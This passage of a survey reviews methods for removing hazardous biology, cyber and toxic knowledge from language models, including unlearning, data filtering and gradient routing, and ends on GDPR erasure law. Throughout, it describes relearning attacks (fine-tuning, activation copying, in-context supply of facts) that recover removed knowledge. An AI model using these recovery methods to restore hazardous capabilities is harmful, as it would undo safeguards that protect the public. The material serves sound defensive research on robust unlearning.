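Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that older methods fail because they damage knowledge that many facts share. A model can become less likely to say that Paris is the capital of France by forgetting that fact, by forgetting what "capital" means, or by forgetting that an answer should follow the word "is". When they unlearned the fact about Paris, it affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. If unlearning hazardous biology mostly disrupts general biology in this way, almost any biology text could repair the damage and bring back the hazardous facts. This would explain why ten general biology texts were enough to restore the RMU model.

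Their method, CIR, filters each change before making it. For one token, the change to a table of weights is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^{\top},$$

where $a$ is the activation entering the layer, $g$ is the gradient (the direction in which the output should move), and $\eta$ is the step size. The effect on another text with activation $b$ is proportional to $a \cdot b$. Suppose the activation for a hazardous fact is (10, 1) and for a harmless one (10, 0), because both are about biology. The products are 101 for the hazardous fact and 100 for the harmless one, so the harmless fact suffers almost as much. If the program first removes the shared part, $a$ becomes (0, 1). The products are then 1 and 0, so the change affects only the hazardous fact.

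Real activations have thousands of entries, so CIR finds the shared part statistically. It computes the average activation over the forget set and the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), then removes both from $a$. It does the same for $g$. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They combined this with a loss called MLP breaking, which pushes the output of the feed-forward layers away from its original direction.

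They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. For the forget set, they wrote three short sentences for each question. They stopped unlearning once the model's error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the model on 80% of the facts for 100 passes and tested it on the other 20%, as Deeb and Roger had done.

After this attack, the drop in biology accuracy from CIR was 80 times as large as the drop from the best older method. The ratio is so large mainly because the older method barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy can fall by only about 40 points before it reaches chance, so the older method must have lowered it by at most about half a point.

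In 50 unlearning runs tested with the same attack, the knowledge that the model lost before its general performance fell by 0.1% stayed lost, but the attack usually recovered knowledge lost after that point. Deeb and Roger had allowed general performance to fall by 5%, which may partly explain why their methods did so badly.

CIR took less than three seconds of computing per fact on one graphics processor, but someone has to write out the facts. Sondej and Yang expect real protection to require removing orders of magnitude more of them. Experts would have to write that list, and publishing it would be dangerous. The list might also need translating, because in a smaller model, ordinary unlearning of the English sentence about Paris affected the Russian version only 16% as strongly and the Portuguese version only 4% as strongly.

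### Moving the change to minor directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured where unlearning changes a model and which of those changes an attack reverses. Most of the change occurred along a few dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of it. A simplified mathematical model gives the fraction reversed along component $k$ after $T$ steps as roughly

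$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations in that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one, 30 steps reverse about 95% of the change in the dominant component but only 3% in the minor one.

By this formula, 3,000 steps would also reverse 95% of the minor change, so the method would delay the knowledge's recovery rather than prevent it. Xiao and colleagues add that minor components carry details specific to each text, so fine-tuning on other facts does not consistently push the model towards restoring them. That is plausible for a list of separate facts but less convincing for a connected subject like virology, where one fact may help a model infer another.

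Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average and the largest components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They used Deeb and Roger's test again. Each entry below gives accuracy on held-out questions before and after the attack, and the last three rows use MLP breaking. SAM is an older technique that trains a model to be less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

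| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% → 57.0% | 29.0% → 69.0% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
| CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| CIR with SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% |
| CIR with MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU without CIR hardly helped, since biology accuracy still returned to 57.5%. On cybersecurity, adding SAM to CIR worked better than adding MCU. CIR with MCU barely reduced general knowledge, lowering MMLU from 65.1% to about 64.6%, but as with RMU, that average could hide a larger loss in ordinary virology.

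The methods start from different accuracies, so their recovery is hard to compare. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared snapshots with similar levels of forgetting. On cybersecurity, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 38.9% with CIR alone and from 23.9% to 32.6% with CIR and MCU. On biology, it rose from 23.2% to 29.6% with CIR alone and from 22.8% to 25.4% with both.

The test has only about 29 held-out biology questions, so the 4.2-point difference in biology accuracy after the attack amounts to little more than one question. The result also depends on how many components MCU removes. When it removed two instead of eight, biology accuracy after the attack was 36.7%, worse than with CIR alone. MCU's advantage is therefore uncertain, but the gap of nearly 30 points between CIR and plain MLP breaking is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

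Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack designed for methods that change activations, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Against CIR with MCU, this raised accuracy only to 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. The attack is a useful stress test, although anyone who had the original model would not need it. Ordinary fine-tuning had recovered more on cybersecurity. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or rounding.

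### Editing the features of a concept

Two other methods use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of "features". Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as baseball or viral infection.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that uses these features to edit weights directly. PISCES finds features that promote words related to the target concept, and a person checks the selection. It then finds the neurons whose fixed vectors contain those features most strongly and rewrites the vectors with the features turned negative. Hong and colleagues had found that ordinary unlearning left these vectors nearly intact.

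Gur-Arieh and colleagues used PISCES to try to erase eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. Accuracy on questions about them fell to 14.3% of its original level in Gemma 2 2B and 7.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned the models on text about each concept, leaving out passages that contained the answers. Accuracy returned to 51.5% of its original level in Gemma and 65.4% in Llama, less than the 79.4% and 93.2% reached after RMU. They had no comparison model that had never been taught the concepts, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the models inferring answers from the new text.

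PISCES did best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball. It did worse on uranium, for which the autoencoder had no good features, and this is discouraging for removing weapons knowledge. The models kept 84% to 88% of their original accuracy on questions about related subjects.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) automatically selects features that are more active on hazardous text than on harmless text. It then fine-tunes the model to suppress these features on the hazardous text while keeping its activations on harmless text close to the original. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.3% to 30.9% on WMDP biology but only from 76.8% to 74.1% on school and college biology. RMU cut the latter score to 67.8%, so CRISP was more selective.

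Ashuach and colleagues call the change CRISP makes persistent because it is in the weights, so nobody can simply switch it off. But their main results include no retraining test, and they leave resistance to adversarial extraction for future work. The training only requires the features to have low activation on certain text, which could happen if the knowledge were suppressed rather than removed. The results are therefore good evidence for more precise unlearning, but not yet for deeper removal.

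### Making toxic text look ordinary

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, a method for removing a model's tendency to write toxic language. REPO uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one toxic and one harmless. A small classifier is trained to predict, from the model's activation for each token, which kind of text the token came from. At the same time, the model is trained to make the classifier fail. Another loss keeps the model's predictions on the harmless text close to the original ones.

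On unfamiliar prompts, REPO lowered Gemma 2B's toxicity score from 0.486 to 0.215. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised the score only to 0.257, restoring about 15% of the lost toxicity, whereas the RMU model's score rose to 0.579. An automated search for jailbreaks and an attack that removes the direction separating the unlearned model from the original each left the REPO model's score at 0.217. GPT-2 Medium regained about 29% of its lost toxicity after fine-tuning. Gemma's MMLU score did not fall.

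REPO withstood three kinds of attack, but ten examples is a small amount of fine-tuning. It also isn't clear that the result would carry over to dangerous facts, because a toxic reply has an obvious harmless counterpart, while a laboratory method may not. Sondej and Yang also point out that harmful tendencies often depend on representations common to many texts, while individual facts depend on rarer ones.

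### Training a new model to imitate the old one

Lee and colleagues take the more drastic approach of training a new model from random weights. In their experiment, a bilingual English-Korean model trained to imitate an English-only model still relearned Korean quickly. But a model that started from random weights and got the same training learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. It had no Korean in its weights at the start, and the outputs it imitated did not teach it any.

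A developer can use this without having a never-taught model. The first step is to unlearn in the usual way, which hides the knowledge from the model's outputs. The next is distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate those outputs. Because this means training a model from scratch, Lee and colleagues also designed a cheaper version, UNDO, that only partly randomises the old weights:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

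Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the rest. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the unlearned model until it reaches at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the wanted tasks, or until it has been through the training data once.

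Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on small models they had trained in Korean or in multiplication and division. They fine-tuned the models on the forgotten material for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and reported the attack that recovered the most. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% as much compute. It worked with labels for only 0.01% of the training data. This is the best-designed test among the newer methods because it includes a comparison with a model that was never taught the material.

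If the same proportion applied to Llama 2 7B, which took 184,000 processor hours to train, UNDO would need about 110,000 to 147,000 hours. It would add much less computation for a developer who already planned to distil a model, as many do to make it cheaper to run.

The evidence on WMDP is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B with $\alpha = 0.25$ and distilled the model on 0.015% as much text as its original training used. In tests with seven attacks, UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resisting relearning and keeping general ability. The researchers suspect the short distillation explains the weaker results, but testing this would take far more computing.

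Distillation can also copy any knowledge that the unlearned model still shows in its outputs. In the arithmetic experiment, a model unlearned with RMU could still solve 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget, compared with 1.3% for another method. The model distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

### The methods side by side

The table covers the models and attacks in the tests above. "Damage" refers to abilities the developers wanted to keep.

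| Method | Model size (weights) | Target | Strongest attack withstood | Damage | Who ran the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 8 billion | Weapons-related knowledge | Many fine-tuning attacks, but not all new settings | Barely fluent in Che and colleagues' test | Developers; Che and colleagues |
| RepNoise | 100 million to 2 billion in outside tests | Harmful answers; Korean; arithmetic; WMDP | Fine-tuning at low learning rates, depending on the seed | No comparable figure | Developers; Lee and colleagues; *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* |
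| CIR | 8 billion | Separate WMDP facts | 100 passes over related facts; near chance on biology only | MMLU down 0.1 to 0.3 points | Developers; Xiao and colleagues |
| CIR with MCU | 8 to 9 billion | Separate WMDP facts; dates | The same, plus copying the original's activations | MMLU down 0.4 to 1.3 points on Llama | Developers |
| CRISP | 2 and 8 billion | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | No retraining test in the main results | MMLU down by up to 2.3 points | None |
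| PISCES | 2 and 8 billion | Eleven concepts | Only partly withstood fine-tuning on related text | Lost 12% to 16% of accuracy on similar subjects | Developers |
| REPO | Up to 2 billion | Toxic language | Ten toxic examples; jailbreak search; activation edits | No loss on MMLU | Developers |
| UNDO | 100 million; 2 billion | Korean; arithmetic; WMDP | 500 steps on forgotten material, on small models | MMLU 4.88% lower on the larger model | Developers |

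### Why the developers' own attack is not enough

Developers choose a few attacks, while someone who holds the weights can choose any they can afford. Let $S$ be the attacks the developers tried, $A$ all the affordable ones, and $R(a)$ the accuracy that attack $a$ recovers. Then

$$\max_{a \in S} R(a) \le \max_{a \in A} R(a).$$

A test therefore shows only that an attacker could recover at least a certain amount, while safety depends on the most they could recover. When the attack is fixed, developers can also keep adjusting the defence until that attack fails. Xiao and colleagues, for example, tried seven values for the number of components to remove and chose partly by how little the retraining attack recovered. They then used the same type of attack for their main results. TAR's trouble with unfamiliar learning rates shows that a defence may work less well when the attacker's settings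 change.

Stronger evidence would come from an outside team that knows exactly how the defence works and has a reason to break it. The team would need to try different data, learning rates and lengths of training, combine fine-tuning with rounding or with edits to activations, and report its best attack. It should repeat this with several random seeds and test written answers as well as multiple choice, on far more than a few dozen questions. It should also run the same attacks on a control model that was never taught the dangerous knowledge.

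CIR has passed a small part of this test. Xiao and colleagues, an outside group with an interest in showing that their addition could improve on CIR, still found that CIR kept biology accuracy below 30% after the attack. But they used the same kind of attack as CIR's developers, a few dozen questions, and a model much smaller than the leading ones.

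## Experiments that keep dangerous knowledge out during training

A developer could release a model that was never taught dangerous knowledge, the same kind of model that most unlearning tests lack as a control. The developer can filter dangerous text out of the training data, or confine what the model learns from that text to parts of the network that can be deleted later.

### Why never learning differs from losing

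Most unlearning methods hide much of the dangerous knowledge instead of removing it from the weights. If a model never trains on the dangerous text, an attacker can't recover that knowledge by subtracting noise or unblocking answers.

In the earlier notation, training on perfectly filtered data produces $A(D_r)$, the model that defines exact unlearning, without first training a model on the full dataset. Real filters miss some documents, so training actually produces $A(D_r \cup M)$, where $M$ is the dangerous text that got through.

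A filtered model can still learn the subject later, from fine-tuning or from a prompt, but it has no earlier knowledge of the subject to build on. The ten general biology texts that restored the RMU model's answers should therefore have little effect on a filtered model.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter works in three steps:

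1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in. This cleared about 92% of the main training data.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted biology. It learned from 198,184 labelled examples.
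3. The program removes documents that score above a threshold, and the developer trains on what remains.

Searching for words takes little computation and leaves the classifier only a small share of the documents to check. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

In their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Using the classifier in the final stage cut the second figure to 4.96%. Much of what a filter removes is harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that catching 98% of the hazardous biology meant accepting a precision of only 44%, so more than half of the flagged documents were false alarms.

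O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model could score well above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore used two harder versions. One drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other has the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second version and showed no loss of general knowledge outside biology.

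The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the forget set for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking (listed earlier as representation rerouting). One would expect this difference if circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge that filtered models never learned.

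The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many people could afford. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think getting good data would be harder, and note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for the test questions, and the forget set consists of scientific papers, so an attacker might spend far less. O'Brien and colleagues also used one learning rate throughout, and a better one might have made the attack faster.

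Filtering gave no protection against a simpler approach, which was to supply the missing information in the prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the summaries of 1,000 biology papers, then gave the filtered models each question along with the relevant summary. The models answered well, as expected from Shumailov and colleagues' tiger argument. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, but fine-tuning them before asking the same open-book questions defeated every combination of defences.

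This matters more if the model can search the web by itself and explain what it finds to a beginner. If the attacker has to find the right paper first, the model adds little to what a search engine provides.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go further than filtering by training models on deliberately false biology, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing which answer sounded right.

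### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%.

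They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% that guessing would score. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points above it. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could be from about 25% to 41%. Even at 41%, the filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

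The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge, so the experiment can't show how well the filter would work on a model that scores 70%. Chen and colleagues also didn't test a fine-tuning attack, leaving that to later research.

Their most useful result may be that a filter using the most accurate classifier in their comparison failed. That classifier took too much compute to run on all the data, so they used it only to recheck documents that a less demanding one had flagged. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They had measured the classifiers on documents written by language models, and real web pages may be different enough to change the ranking. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its classifier's test score alone.

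### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard an entire cookery page, even if only one sentence is about a toxin. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict the placeholder.

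The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The document-filtered model did only as well as one trained with about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and wrote sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", while their performance on biology fell only slightly.

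A model ignorant of a subject might not recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered models trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suspect that the token-filtered model learned to tell familiar words from words it had never been trained on. If so, it could refuse a whole subject but would struggle to tell permitted medical questions from forbidden ones.

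When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for a poor classifier, but the model then lost more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. The labels came from models far more capable than the ones being trained, and a developer training the most capable model in the world would have no such model to provide labels.

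Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a very large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses.

### How quickly do filtered models relearn?

The answer depends heavily on what counts as relearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data and then fine-tuned the models on medical papers from PubMed. They counted the tokens a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives these counts in millions. RMU here is an extra step applied to the filtered model.

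| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one novel, which is hard to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 300 million.

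Part of the explanation is probably the standard the filtered model had to match. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with an unfiltered model that had trained on educational web pages, not on PubMed. Fine-tuning therefore taught the filtered model the layout and phrasing of medical papers, which the unfiltered model had seen much less of. The filtered model could catch up on predicting the text while still having less medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions, and familiarity with a style of writing doesn't help to answer those.

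Results from Shilov and colleagues support this interpretation. They trained small models on Wikipedia, with and without its biology articles, and then fine-tuned them on biology articles. The filtered models needed 85 to 92 million biology tokens to catch up, while a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. The unfiltered model had seen about 137 million biology tokens in training, so the filtered models needed around two thirds of that amount and seem to have had only a modest head start.

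Rathi and Radford used PubMed in the same way as Glarou and Jaggi, and their results fall in between. For a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

The last column of the table comes from Glarou and Jaggi's own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. These steps did little general damage, perhaps because ordinary training continued between them, whereas gradient ascent on a finished model usually wrecks it. The method's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, and at the largest size relearning took 20 times as many tokens. Even so, the 2.09 million tokens needed for relearning were only 0.01% of what the model had trained on, and every model caught up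 in the end. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each setting, so chance could account for some of the differences.

With enough of the right data, a model can fully relearn what a filter removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that read protein sequences instead of words and compares their predictions with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match. A filtered model with 3 billion weights scored 0.116 lower than the unfiltered one on viral proteins. After further training on the withheld sequences, it had no measurable disadvantage. The documents that a filter removes are therefore worth guarding, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs.

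### Routing knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Filtering wastes whatever the removed text could have taught trusted users, and it fails whenever the labels do. Gradient routing addresses both problems by controlling where in the network a model learns. In ordinary training, every document can adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a mask that depends on the document. In its simplest form, the update to weight $\theta_i$ after document $x$ is

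$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ is the step size. If the mask $m_i(x)$ is 1, the weight learns as usual. If it is 0, the document leaves that weight alone. A developer can set the masks so that virology papers adjust only a reserved group of neurons, and delete the group after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. It masks the error signal as it passes back through chosen layers. In one experiment, they routed what a model learned about predicting the word "California" to a single position in the residual stream. The words most closely tied to that position afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had routed only "California" there.

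They call this absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned something about a topic, they help predict other text on that topic, even if nobody has labelled it. The model then makes smaller errors on that text, so the rest of the network learns less from it. Filtering has no such effect, because the whole network learns from any document the filter misses.

Cloud and colleagues tested deletion on a small model trained on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests or trees as forbidden. When some of those stories lacked labels, routing removed more of the forbidden knowledge than filtering did. Routing also made the model perform worse on the other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it performed.

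They also tried virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing just 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the model's error by 1.94 on general text and 1.69 on biology papers. Brief training on general text fixed most of this damage. After the researchers retrained the model on two of the biology documents, its error was still 0.18 higher on biology than before the deletion, but only 0.03 higher on general text. This is some evidence of selective removal, though retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

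### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues described a version designed for mislabelled documents, selective gradient masking. It sets aside a few neurons and attention heads (the units that make up the attention part) in every layer and treats documents in three ways:

- If the label says a document is dangerous, the whole network helps to predict the text, but only the reserved part learns from it.
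- If the label says a document is safe, training switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
- If the label is uncertain, everything takes part and everything learns.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The researchers measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text leaks into the rest of the network by training a model on English and Spanish stories and then deleting its knowledge of Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If they had only filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but those are tiny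 models, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

The Wikipedia experiment was more realistic. Its labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which gives each article a single main subject, so articles labelled as medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. A model with 254 million weights learned less biology with masking than with either filter. It also learned more about the neighbouring subjects with masking than with the strict filter.

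Masking made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. Undoing it took 350 fine-tuning steps, the same as for the strict filter, compared with 325 for the weak filter and 50 for RMU. Some of that resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse overall. When the researchers adjusted for this, its advantage over the weak filter faded later in fine-tuning.

### GRAM

Selective gradient masking gives a developer two models from one training run, with the knowledge and without it. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, extends this to several subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added four small modules to the feed-forward part of every layer, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code that a company might want to restrict. The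 output of the enlarged part is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{5} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the ordinary core, $E_2$ to $E_5$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. The four switches give $2^4 = 16$ configurations. A vaccine laboratory could have virology switched on and cybersecurity off, while the public version had all four off.

Anthropic, which worked on the method with the research company AE Studio, describes a basic design in which a virology paper passes through the core and the virology module, but only the module learns from it. In the experiments, though, the core of the main model, which had 800 million weights, also learned from about half of the batches of dual-use text. This improved performance on the restricted subjects but made the separation less complete. On some batches of general text, training also switched on a randomly chosen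 module, so that the core would work with or without it.

Roland and colleagues score a model by how far an ordinary one would have to train to match it:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training steps at which the ordinary model reaches the same error}}{\text{training steps in its full run}}.$$

A score of 1 means a model predicts a subject's text as well as the fully trained ordinary model does, and a lower score means it predicts the text worse.

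Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, with little effect on performance on general text. To test whether the knowledge would return, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each deleted subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while the same fine-tuning mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after training. The researchers say this test represents a limited attacker, and they expect more data to restore some of the knowledge, even in filtered models.

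They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and for both methods the gap between restricted and permitted subjects widened as the models grew. These results are also some of the best evidence that filtering keeps working at larger sizes. However, they trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion weights, and at 5 billion GRAM's score on the subject it was meant to keep didn't fit the trend.

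With perfect labels, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. It trains a model on general text, freezes it, and then trains a small set of extra weights for each subject. GRAM was better at combining several subjects at once, and it worked much better when labels were missing. When only half of the training data had labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, while filtering and the extra weights both scored 0.85.

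GRAM's main advantage over filtering is that it takes less computation. Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, one with no restricted subjects and four with one each. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, so GRAM used a fifth as much computation.

### Limits of prevention

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Adding it to a commercial training system would be complicated, and nobody knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

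The scores are also a poor measure of danger. Predicting the next word of a virology paper depends largely on knowing ordinary English, so a model that knows no virology can still do fairly well. GRAM's score of 0.60 with half the labels means the model predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. None of the GRAM experiments tested real tasks, so they don't show whether such a model could help someone in a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues did test answers to questions, but only on models too weak to compete with others of their size.

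A harder problem is that dangerous knowledge overlaps with general science. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine increased the error on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44, about a third as much, while the error on other subjects barely changed. A filter for a few laboratory methods might do less damage because it is narrower than one for all of medicine. But it would also leave in more general biology, and Cloud and colleagues warn that a model might still learn enough from that to be dangerous.

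Developers also have to choose the targets before training. If a new threat comes to light a year later, they have no module to switch off, and filtering out the relevant knowledge means paying for another training run. If they filtered out too much, adding it back costs less. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could train a filtered model first and add the missing subject afterwards for trusted users.

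None of this helps with models that already exist. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a finished model. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. Masking alone kept new hazardous material out of the original blocks but did not remove the hazardous knowledge already there. With the full method, the model still scored 64.3% on WMDP after the researchers deleted the new blocks. They needed a separate clean-up step to remove the remaining knowledge. That step is unlearning after training, so it needs the same retraining tests as any other unlearning method.

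## Deletion duties in law and what developers do in practice

Data protection law lets people demand that a company delete information about them. Separate AI safety rules require developers of the most capable models to limit the risk that those models help with weapons or cyberattacks. Both bear on what a model knows, but the official texts rarely mention unlearning by name and leave open whether it would meet the legal requirements.

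### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay. This right applies only on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent, or the company had no lawful basis for using the data. There are also exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

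A developer that trains on scraped web pages usually has no consent from the people mentioned in them, so it may instead claim a legitimate interest in using the data. People can then object for reasons related to their situation, and the developer must stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh their interests.

The woman who moved to escape a violent former partner would probably have a strong case under these rules. A developer that finds her address in its training data can delete that record. Whether it must also deal with a model already trained on the record depends on whether the weights count as personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

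### Do weights count as personal data?

In 2023 and 2024, regulators took different views on whether language models contain personal data, which *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* (Francis, Do and Gray) compares. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because training turns text into "abstract mathematical representations" that reflect general patterns rather than particular people. It also said that nobody could fully reconstruct the training data from the model. Denmark's regulator had assumed much the same the year before. It accepted that an attack on a model might identify someone, and would have treated this as a data breach, but it did not think the risk made the model itself personal data.

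If they are right, Article 17 covers the training records and the model's answers, and a company doesn't have to change the weights. But Hamburg's point about reconstruction is weak, since one recovered line is enough to expose the woman's address. The argument from abstraction is also weak. Training turns facts about TOFU's invented authors into the same kind of numbers, and models can still state which prizes those authors won.

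The technology lawyer David Rosenthal argued that the answer depends on who uses the model and what they ask. On this reading, the same model involves personal data when the former partner types in the woman's name, but not when a student asks for help with algebra. Other critics compared weights to encrypted data, which looks like noise but still contains the message.

### Opinion 28/2024

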